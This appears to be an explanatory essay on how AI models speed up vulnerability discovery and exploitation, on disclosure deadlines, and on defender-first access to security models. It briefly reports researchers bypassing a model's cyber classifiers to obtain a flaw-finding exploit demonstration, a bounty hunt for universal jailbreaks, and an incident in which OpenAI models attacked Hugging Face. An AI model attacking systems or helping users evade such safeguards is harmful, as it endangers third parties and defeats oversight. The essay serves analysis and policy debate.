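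Attackers exploited two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut both before and after the flaws were disclosed. The zero-day attacks came in late August. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used AI models to build working exploits of their own. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits the attackers had built with models. Riley reports that in one case the attackers controlled the victim's whole network within minutes of getting in.

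Many AI-written exploits do not work. Markovic quotes Google's complaint about a flood of exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". Defenders have to test these to find out which patches are urgent, much as maintainers have to check worthless bug reports. Counts of newly published exploits may exaggerate the danger because they include exploits that don't work.

### The race after release

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. The current speed of exploitation is harder to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives figures for 2025 from the security company Rapid7. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the US government's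 list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation* puts the average for 2026 at about 8 hours, down from 53 days in 2024. These figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, and Rapid7's at least are clearly defined.

Defenders have meanwhile become slower. ThreatCluster cites Verizon's 2026 report, which found that the median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using had risen to 43 days, and that the share of organisations that fully patched such flaws had fallen from 38% to 26%. This may be partly because they now have many more patches to install.

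A simple model shows who loses most when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose half of the machines that still need a fix install it every h days. The share still open t days after release is then

2^(−t/h)

The table applies this to three invented groups of machines.

| Machines | Half install within | Open after 30 days | Open after 5 days | Open after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 2 days | under 0.01% | 18% | 84% |
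| Office computers | 7 days | 5% | 61% | 95% |
| Hospital devices | 180 days | 89% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Updating promptly protects people almost completely if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but it barely helps against the first attacks if they need only 12 hours. Nearly all the hospital devices were open to attack in either case. The problem for them is that when exploits are easy to build, it becomes worthwhile to attack through many flaws that nobody would have bothered with before.

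The jyn.dev essay *a year to fix security* argues that frontier models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining hard part is deploying the fixes. This is a fair description of a company that owns its code, but it is too optimistic about patching in open-source software, where more than 4,000 reported flaws have no known patch. The patching and deployment problems both limit how much wider access to flaw-finding models can help defenders. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed. Before then, each extra person who knows about the flaw can leak it, and releasing a patch starts a race to exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it.

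The flaws exist whether or not defenders look for them, so this is a poor reason to stop looking. But it does justify giving access first to people who can fix what they find, and spending money on the later steps as well. The hospital would benefit more from a few paid weeks of the volunteers' time and a maintenance visit in June than from another thousand searches of Pixmill.

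## How long to keep a flaw secret

Thousands of reported flaws are still waiting for a patch, and finders have to decide how long to keep them secret. A long disclosure deadline gives maintainers time to write and test a fix. But it also gives other people time to find the same flaw, and it lets vendors who are in no hurry delay the work. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that the usual 90-day deadline had become too long, though they shortened it in different ways.

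### Why neither zero nor forever

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents the best-known economic model of the problem. In the model, a public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm to its customers, so without outside pressure it releases the patch later than would be best for everyone. The public body can't order the vendor to hurry, but it can press the vendor by threatening to publish the flaw, since attacks after publication would harm the vendor too.

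A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why the best deadline lies somewhere in the middle. Suppose that a patch released after t days costs the vendor $36 million divided by t, since rushing is expensive. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, users lose an expected $10,000 a day to attackers who have found it themselves. Once it is public and still unpatched, they lose $160,000 a day. The vendor feels a quarter of these losses, through lost sales and a worse reputation, so it chooses t to minimise

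36,000,000/t + ¼ × (users' losses up to day t)

If nobody ever publishes, the vendor does best by taking 120 days. If the finder publishes at once, it takes 30. For any deadline in between, it releases the patch on the day of the deadline, because finishing earlier costs more than it saves and finishing later exposes its customers to public attacks. The totals, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Deadline | Patch released | Vendor's cost | Users' losses | Total |
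|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, published at once | day 30 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| 30 days | day 30 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 60 days | day 60 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 90 days | day 90 | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Never published | day 120 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The best deadline in this example is 60 days. If more frequent rediscovery raised the losses from secret attacks to $40,000 a day, the best deadline would fall to 30 days, which is roughly the argument that Project Zero and Anthropic now make. A deadline below 30 days would not help even if secret attacks became more costly still, as long as public ones remained worse. The vendor takes 30 days to patch even a public flaw, so an earlier date would only add days of public exposure. A shorter deadline would make sense only if patching became cheaper. If AI cut the cost of patching to a quarter, the vendor could be ready in 15 days.

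All this assumes that the vendor can fix flaws faster by spending more. Pixmill's two volunteers have no sales to lose and can't work more hours. With the backlog in the earlier example, they finish on day 95 whatever the deadline is, so a shorter deadline only lets attackers read about the flaws sooner.

### Users who do not install the patch

In the example above, the danger ends when the patch comes out. In Choi, Fershtman and Gandal's model (*Network Security*, 2010), however, a patch protects only the users who install it, and its release helps attackers work out the flaw and attack everyone else.

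Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, added an attacker who wants a profit. Canann uses "disclosure" to mean the release of an update, since the update gives the flaw away. Each user has a weight θ between 0 and 1 for how much is at stake. The software is worth θv to that user, an attack does damage θD, and installing the update costs c. If the attacker is going to use the flaw that the update revealed, a user installs it only when

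θ > c / (v + D)

If installing the patch costs $50 and v + D is $1,000, users with a weight below 0.05 don't install it. The attacker can rob them at no cost, or pay to search for a new zero-day that works on everyone.

Suppose a zero-day would bring in $1 million and a search has a 20% chance of finding one. Searching is profitable only if it costs less than $200,000. If it costs $300,000, the attacker stays away until an update reveals a flaw, so releasing the update causes attacks that would not otherwise happen. If it costs $30,000, the attacker will search anyway, and withholding the update no longer keeps anyone safe. Canann concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is cheap and enough users install updates, though it may not be the best policy even then.

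AI has made searching for flaws much easier, which on this reasoning strengthens the case for disclosure. It has also made more realistic Canann's simplifying assumption that attackers can turn an update into an exploit without effort. That was not true in 2019, but it is much closer to true now. Users who never update, such as the owner of the photo kiosk, are worse off either way.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a disclosure deadline to protect users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and building an exploit from the patch must take long enough for users to install the patch first. The paper argues that AI is weakening all three conditions, and that the protection a deadline once gave "dissolves" as the cost of searching for flaws approaches zero. That last claim is too strong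 for now. Even if someone else found 80% of secret flaws within a year, most would still be undiscovered by others after a month, so it would still be worth keeping flaws secret for a short period.

### Two new deadlines

Researchers at Project Zero had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline (Project Zero, 2019). It has adjusted the rule several times since. In one trial, it published details on day 90 even if the vendor had patched the flaw earlier (Willis, 2020). It replaced this with "90+30", under which, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, users had 30 days to install it before the details came out (Willis, 2021).

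On 13 November 2026 Project Zero went back to the 2020 rule under the name "Full 90". Project Zero now publishes a flaw's details after 90 days, regardless of when the vendor patches it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor patches a flaw on day 47 and the details come out on day 90. Users have 43 days to install the patch, compared with 30 under the previous rule. If the patch arrives on day 90, they have no time before the details come out, instead of the previous 30 days. Each day sooner that a vendor patches now gives its users an extra day to install the patch, which was not so under the previous rule.

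Silvanovich gives two reasons for dropping the separate 30 days. The first is that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gave users a false sense of secrecy. The second is that the old rule required a lot of negotiation over whether a vendor had fixed a flaw and whether it deserved a 14-day grace period, and the team could no longer keep up with so many more flaws to report. The team will still check whether vendors fix the flaws, but the result won't change the disclosure date.

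Anthropic announced its change three days later. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, it will publish flaws of high or critical severity after 30 days and all others after 45. It previously allowed 90 days for both. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

This deadline is shorter than Project Zero's but much more flexible. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. The company can also adjust the deadline if a fix is exceptionally complex or the same mistake turns up in many projects. Both organisations allow only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, though Anthropic may add another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix.

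The new deadlines also don't cover findings that no person at Anthropic or its partner firms has reviewed. These made up 63% of Anthropic's reports by November. If that share holds, the 30-day and 45-day limits will apply to a little over a third of what Anthropic sends out. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that the company had not said which deadline applies to the unreviewed findings.

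The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich is right about discovery, but the expected harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on both the chance of an attack and the damage it would do. In the example with the vendor, a less harmful flaw would justify a longer deadline. Project Zero can use a single deadline because it reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security. Anthropic reports many lesser ones, so it makes sense for it to have two. However, somebody has to decide which flaws are serious, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, who can therefore gain 15 days by rating a flaw "medium".

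They also disagree about how much time users need to install a patch. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. Its own tests, in which Mythos Preview tried to build exploits from patches, seem to support Project Zero's view that such a wait is pointless. But the model failed on more than half of the flaws, and withholding the details of those might still have slowed an attacker.

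Vendors of some systems cannot meet either deadline. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, which many vendors may have to adopt together. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which it kept secret for 216 days. Otherwise it expects vendors to plan for publication before a patch is ready, for example by temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program. That might work for Pixmill's messaging app, which could refuse to open one type of picture for a week. It would be much harder for the hospital scanner, which has to display pictures.

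### One flaw under both policies

Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw on 1 March 2027. Under Project Zero's policy, it becomes public on 30 April. Anthropic's default date is 31 March, but that can change depending on the patch and on whether the maintainer gets an extension.

| Patch released | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | details on 30 April, 40 days after the patch | first details on 21 March, full details on 20 April |
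| 10 April | details on 30 April, 20 days after the patch | details on 31 March, 10 days before the patch; with an extension, first details on 10 April and full details on 10 May |
| 20 May | details on 30 April, 20 days before the patch | details on 31 March, or on 14 April with an extension |

Anthropic's policy gives the maintainer of the 10 April patch a strong reason to stay in touch, because asking for the extension avoids ten days in which the flaw would be public but unpatched. Project Zero's policy gives the same maintainer 20 days to spare without asking for anything. But in 2028, when Project Zero's period falls to 30 days, the patch would be ten days late and no extension would be available.

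### What vendors and maintainers object to

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They mainly objected that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Silvanovich accepted this, so the deadline falls in stages over 14 months.

Some vendors also expected to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that this has already happened at some companies. It argues that the distortion should fade as more researchers set deadlines, since vendors would then have to rank flaws by how much harm they could do. This is a fair answer for a company that can hire people, but two volunteers would just miss more deadlines if every report had one.

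The vendors also worried that a company with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. The stages are meant to prevent this too, but whether they do depends on how fast vendors can get at fixing flaws.

Based on the figures so far, 60 days seems realistic for a well-run company and 30 days difficult. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI and software flaws, reports that Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. At that speed, Chrome would miss a 30-day deadline for more than half of these reports. The median was 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system with finding the flaw. We can't tell whether AI sped up the fixes, since those reports may have explained the flaws better or concerned easier ones.

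Other vendors are much slower. The Zero Day Initiative's latest figures cover six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. The median time to a fix was 148 days, longer than the initiative's 120-day deadline. That was the highest median in the series, though the sample is small. *SoK* found no noticeable drop in the time from report to fix across its sources.

It also found no noticeable shortening of the time from disclosure to attack. Silvanovich, however, says it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. Both can be true, because laboratory tests and cases like PaperCut show what a capable attacker can do with a particular flaw, while most attackers may still be working at their old speed. Project Zero and Anthropic are preparing for those attackers to catch up. That seems sensible, but part of the danger they cite has yet to appear in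 the overall numbers.

Open-source maintainers mostly object that they have no time. Anthropic promises to send useful guidance with each report, include a patch where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before reporting many flaws to one project. It also offers free scans to maintainers of critical projects and six months' free use of its models to some of them.

Agreeing on a pace helps, but it can keep a flaw secret for longer than 30 days, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. If Pixmill's volunteers asked for one flaw a month and Anthropic had eight, it would report the last one seven months after the first, and the 30 days would bring that flaw's time in secret to about eight months. The volunteers might well prefer this, but other people could find the flaw during the wait, just as they could after the report.

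OpenAI, by contrast, has set no deadline. It said in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that models would find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer has not been diligent enough.

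This suits Pixmill's volunteers, who would probably fix the flaw as soon as they could anyway, but it works less well for a large vendor that would rather spend its money elsewhere. Project Zero's researchers tried something similar for a decade and got slow fixes. OpenAI's right to publish puts some pressure on vendors, but much less than a publication date they know in advance.

### Publishing flaws that have no patch

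A firm deadline means that everyone, including criminals, will sometimes learn of a flaw before users can fix it. This is deliberate because, as Schneier argued, the threat of publication works only if the researcher really will publish.

Until recently, vendors seldom missed the disclosure deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, or 4.5%. It argued that so few disclosures made little difference to attackers. A typical report covered only one part of a complete attack, and anyone with the skill and money to build the rest could usually find another flaw to use. The patch also tended to arrive soon after the deadline, and attackers were more likely to be detected once defenders knew what to look for. The deadlines also made vendors faster. One responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

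This was a good argument in 2025, but AI has weakened two of its steps. Building the rest of an attack now takes less skill and money, as the $2,000 Windows exploits showed. The number of unpatched flaws that become public may also rise a lot. Since February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period, which left 60 unpatched. The new policy has no grace period. If it had applied all along and vendors had kept to the same timetable, Project Zero would have published 298 flaws without a patch, or 15%, even before any cut in the deadline to 60 days. Vendors would probably have worked faster without a grace period, so 15% is too high as a forecast, but it shows how much the policy depends on their speeding up.

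Schneier's point that attackers may already know about a flaw is stronger now that AI models can find flaws. Even critics of a 30-day deadline would find it hard to defend 90 days for a flaw that a cheap open-weight model finds on every attempt. But publishing without a patch still helps attackers a great deal when the flaw took a thousand runs of the best available model to find.

Anthropic is about to test this with some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago but did not publish when its old deadline passed. It is now giving the maintainers another 30 days, after which it plans to put the reports on its public dashboard. It has not said how many flaws this affects. If it publishes them, maintainers will take the new deadlines more seriously, but attackers will get a list of serious flaws that have gone unpatched for at least four months.

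Project Zero has also tried giving the public early notice of flaws. Since a trial that Willis (2025) announced, it has named only the vendor, the product and the date within about a week of each report. This could help the developers of the messaging app prepare for an urgent Pixmill update. Project Zero thought that so little detail would not help attackers, since all complex software has flaws. That is still right for a product as large as Windows, but less certain for a small library, because an attacker with a capable model can search all of its code once the notice gives them a reason to look.

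### Laws that put governments on the list

People who find a flaw do not always control who else learns of it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. This applies even to flaws that nobody has exploited, and a patch is very unlikely to be ready that soon. The rules also restrict what researchers can publish before a patch exists, and forbid them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor.

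In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud privately told the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library used by a vast number of programs, about a critical flaw in it. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

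Critics fear that China's intelligence services use the reports to attack people before a patch is out. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state groups. The timing is consistent with this but is weak evidence by itself, since those groups were also getting better at finding flaws. Still, China has a clear incentive to use the reports because it can require companies to hand over flaws, while the United States has to find or buy the ones it considers keeping secret.

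Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products, but only those that attackers are already using. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this for security reasons.

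Nobody exploited Pixmill's flaw before the patch, so the European duty would not have applied. Under the Chinese rules, a company selling the messaging app in China would have had two days to report the flaw after the volunteers warned it. That gives the volunteers a reason not to warn the company, which would leave its users waiting longer for the fix.

While the European law was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists objected in an open letter that dozens of agencies would end up holding details of unpatched flaws. They feared that spies or criminals would steal these details, or that the agencies would use the flaws themselves. Project Zero's experience gives some support to the worry about leaks. By default, it does not share reports with affected third parties, because it has seen early sharing raise the risk of leaks and slow patches.

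The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, 27 national teams and ENISA each had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. The option to delay sharing exists partly to limit the number of recipients. A leak also does less harm under the European law than under the Chinese rules, because at least one attacker already has the flaw. Early warning can also help other countries look for the same attack. But one attacker using a flaw against a few targets does far less damage than hundreds using it against everyone, as the rise in attacks after disclosure showed long before AI could write exploits.

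## Giving defenders a capable model first

Under defender-first access, the developer of a model that finds thousands of flaws gives it to selected defenders before anyone else, hoping they will fix the worst flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The developer can therefore act before a flaw is found, whereas a disclosure deadline determines only when the public learns of a flaw someone has already found. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes. The value of the head start depends on how far behind attackers are and on who counts as a defender.

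### Anthropic's partners, filters and tiers

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. The launch partners Anthropic named included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs, and stage attacks on their own systems.

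On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It picked organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

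A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which anyone could use, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for dangerous requests. When they detect a request about cyberattacks, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which doesn't have this block on security work.

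Classifiers assess a request by how it looks because they can't detect what the user will do with the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who slightly evades the classifiers still gets little of use in an attack.

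The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes everyone who uses Fable 5 for spreadsheets and essays. Pixmill's volunteers, who want to know whether a malformed picture can overwrite memory, would trigger them far more often. The classifiers seem hard to bypass. Outsiders in an Anthropic bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first test.

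Security professionals can also apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards. At first the company's vetting scheme had a single level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Since 6 October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | individuals and organisations | organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
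| Work it allows | analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | building exploits, authorised break-in tests | authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

One of Pixmill's volunteers or a member of the hospital's security staff could apply for Defense Access with a paid account, a passport and perhaps a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

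Individuals cannot get Red Team Access, the lowest tier that covers building exploits. This is understandable, but it means a volunteer who maintains a library alone may not be able to check how serious a flaw is by having a model try to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues learned how serious the FreeBSD flaw was only because a model tried to write an exploit for it.

Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also records what members do, with some exemptions, to look for misuse. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems or on bug bounties (programmes that pay for reported flaws). A security firm that wants to use a model for its clients needs separate approval for each service.

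### OpenAI's tiers and its August pause

OpenAI launched its rival scheme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's, though still gated. Ordinary customers can have OpenAI's models review code and write patches, but they get little help with exploits, even for flaws already public. In an example from OpenAI, the default GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites, and pointed the user to the programme for vetted users.

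Approved users join one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on several general models for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Individuals can apply, but OpenAI requires them to prove their identity and log in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. It adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Organisations need further approval to use the stronger GPT-6 Cyber.

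Blue members get looser safeguards only on models that are no longer the best. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest, they face the same refusals as the general public unless their organisation also has Red. OpenAI warns that no purchase or contract guarantees approval. Among other things, it weighs how much an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that may well be sensible but that a rejected applicant would find hard to dispute.

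On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it was still developing. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as running the model in isolated environments.

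OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account eleven days later. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. One reason was Astra, and the other was an incident in which OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. New monitoring now used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

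Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's own statements were more cautious and referred to preliminary evidence. Either way, by late November ordinary customers could use GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards, and Red members could use it with fewer refusals. A developer can therefore treat a model as too dangerous to run on its own unsecured computers in August and sell a filtered version by autumn. Whether that is reckless depends almost entirely on how well the filters work.

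### Eighteen days of export controls

Governments can also decide who gets a model, as the United States did on 12 June. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the American defenders to whom it had given Mythos 5.

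The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had also learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's classifiers. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

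Access came back in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | the Commerce Department imposes the licence rule and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | a list of approved organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | the Commerce Department withdraws the rule |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

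The list of 26 June covered major American firms and government agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Foreign partners waited longer. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that losing access to Mythos had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

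Officials never explained the standard they had applied. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether other models had the same abilities and what would restore access. In July the undersecretary in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that it is also unsettled whether a model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export.

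This episode shows a weakness of defender-first access that has nothing to do with attackers. When defenders depend on a model that runs on one company's computers, a single export-control letter can cut all of them off at any time. A hospital that had built its security checks around Mythos 5 would have gone at least two weeks without them. Export controls can still be a reasonable tool against foreign spies.

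### A race with a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit*, the paper by Landolt and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out whether a head start helps and how long it should last. It treats the release of a model as a three-player game. The AI company moves first and chooses how many rounds attackers must wait for the new model. A defender and an attacker then race over a small number of flaws for 48 seven-day rounds.

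In each one-week round, each side tries one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it. The chance that a step succeeds depends on the model that side currently has. A shipped patch reaches about a ninth of all machines each round, so full protection takes nine more weeks. Damage in a round is proportional to the share of machines without the patch.

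Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last round, finding each side's best move at each point, and repeat this for every possible waiting period. The company then picks the period that best balances less damage against the cost of delaying its product.

Much of the result follows from simple arithmetic. If a step succeeds with probability p in each round, it takes 1/p rounds on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the chance of finding a flaw in a given round at 0.31, writing a patch at 0.31, testing it at 0.37 and building an exploit at 0.26. Shipping always takes one round. With Opus 4.6, finding drops to 0.22 and building an exploit to 0.14. The averages are then:

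- attacker with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds, or 50 days
- defender with Mythos Preview: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds, or 71 days
- attacker with Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds, or 82 days

A defender with Opus 4.6 needs about 13.2 rounds by the same method. That gives four possible races:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is ahead |
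|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | round 7.1 | round 10.2 | attacker, by 3.1 rounds |
| Neither side | round 11.7 | round 13.2 | attacker, by 1.5 rounds |
| Defender only | round 11.7 | round 10.2 | defender, by 1.5 rounds |
| Attacker only | round 7.1 | round 13.2 | attacker, by 6.1 rounds |

Giving the better model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, while giving it only to the defender reverses that lead, though modestly. After 1.5 rounds, the patch has reached only about 17% of machines, so the average attacker still finds most of them unpatched. The defender benefits because the unpatched share keeps shrinking after that.

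The full game, which allows for luck and for the attacker's second route through the patch, gives similar results. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When attackers were limited to Opus 4.6, it fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by 28%. With two flaws in play, the company's best choice was a head start for defenders of 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowered attack frequency to 0.27, nearly as good a result as never giving attackers the model.

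Equal access raised the number of attacks in the game, but the defender's losses fell slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, presumably because patches also arrived sooner. So the game supports choosing a head start over general release much more strongly than it supports the idea that general release leaves defenders worse off than before.

### Where the success rates come from

Landolt and colleagues had a panel of five "experts" estimate the success rates from benchmark results, rather than measuring them. All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, playing different roles such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. To test how much the estimates mattered, they redrew the rates at random 150 times for each new model, within the range of the panel's disagreement. A head start came out best in 80% to 95% of the draws. This is a useful check on the panel's disagreements, but it cannot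 catch mistakes that all five experts share, and there are likely to be many because one model played every role.

The panel probably underestimated how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview's success rate was less than twice that of Opus 4.6, but in ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks the panel was shown, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws. If Opus 4.6 had a tenth of Mythos Preview's success rate, an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 would need about 43 rounds instead of 11.7, and a head start would be worth far more.

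The head start helps less, however, if some steps take less time than a full round. Landolt and colleagues chose seven-day rounds based on the 63 days that software companies take on average to fix a flaw. That suits the defender's slow steps but is much too long for a model's attempt at an exploit, which can take hours. If finding flaws, writing patches and building exploits each take a day per attempt, while testing and shipping still take a week, the attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit after about 12 days and the defender with Mythos Preview ships a patch after about 32. The attacker therefore wins despite the defender's head start, for flaws that Opus 4.6 can exploit.

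A head start is valuable for flaws that only the newest model can exploit, such as those behind a browser's stronger defences, but it does little about easier ones. Faster testing and installation of patches would help more with those, which agrees with the result in the game that patch testing and patch writing had the largest effect on the defender's losses.

The 168-day figure is much less trustworthy than the general result because it depends on the loss caused by delay, which Landolt and colleagues had no data for. They set this loss at 0.05 per round, where 1 is the damage from one round of attacks on an unpatched flaw. They chose that value from the range where the best waiting period is neither zero nor the maximum, so the result was bound to fall in between. At 0.05, waiting 24 rounds causes a loss of 1.2 and saves the defender 3.48. At 0.15, the loss would be 3.6, and releasing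 the model to everyone immediately would be better than waiting 24 rounds, though a shorter wait could still be better than either.

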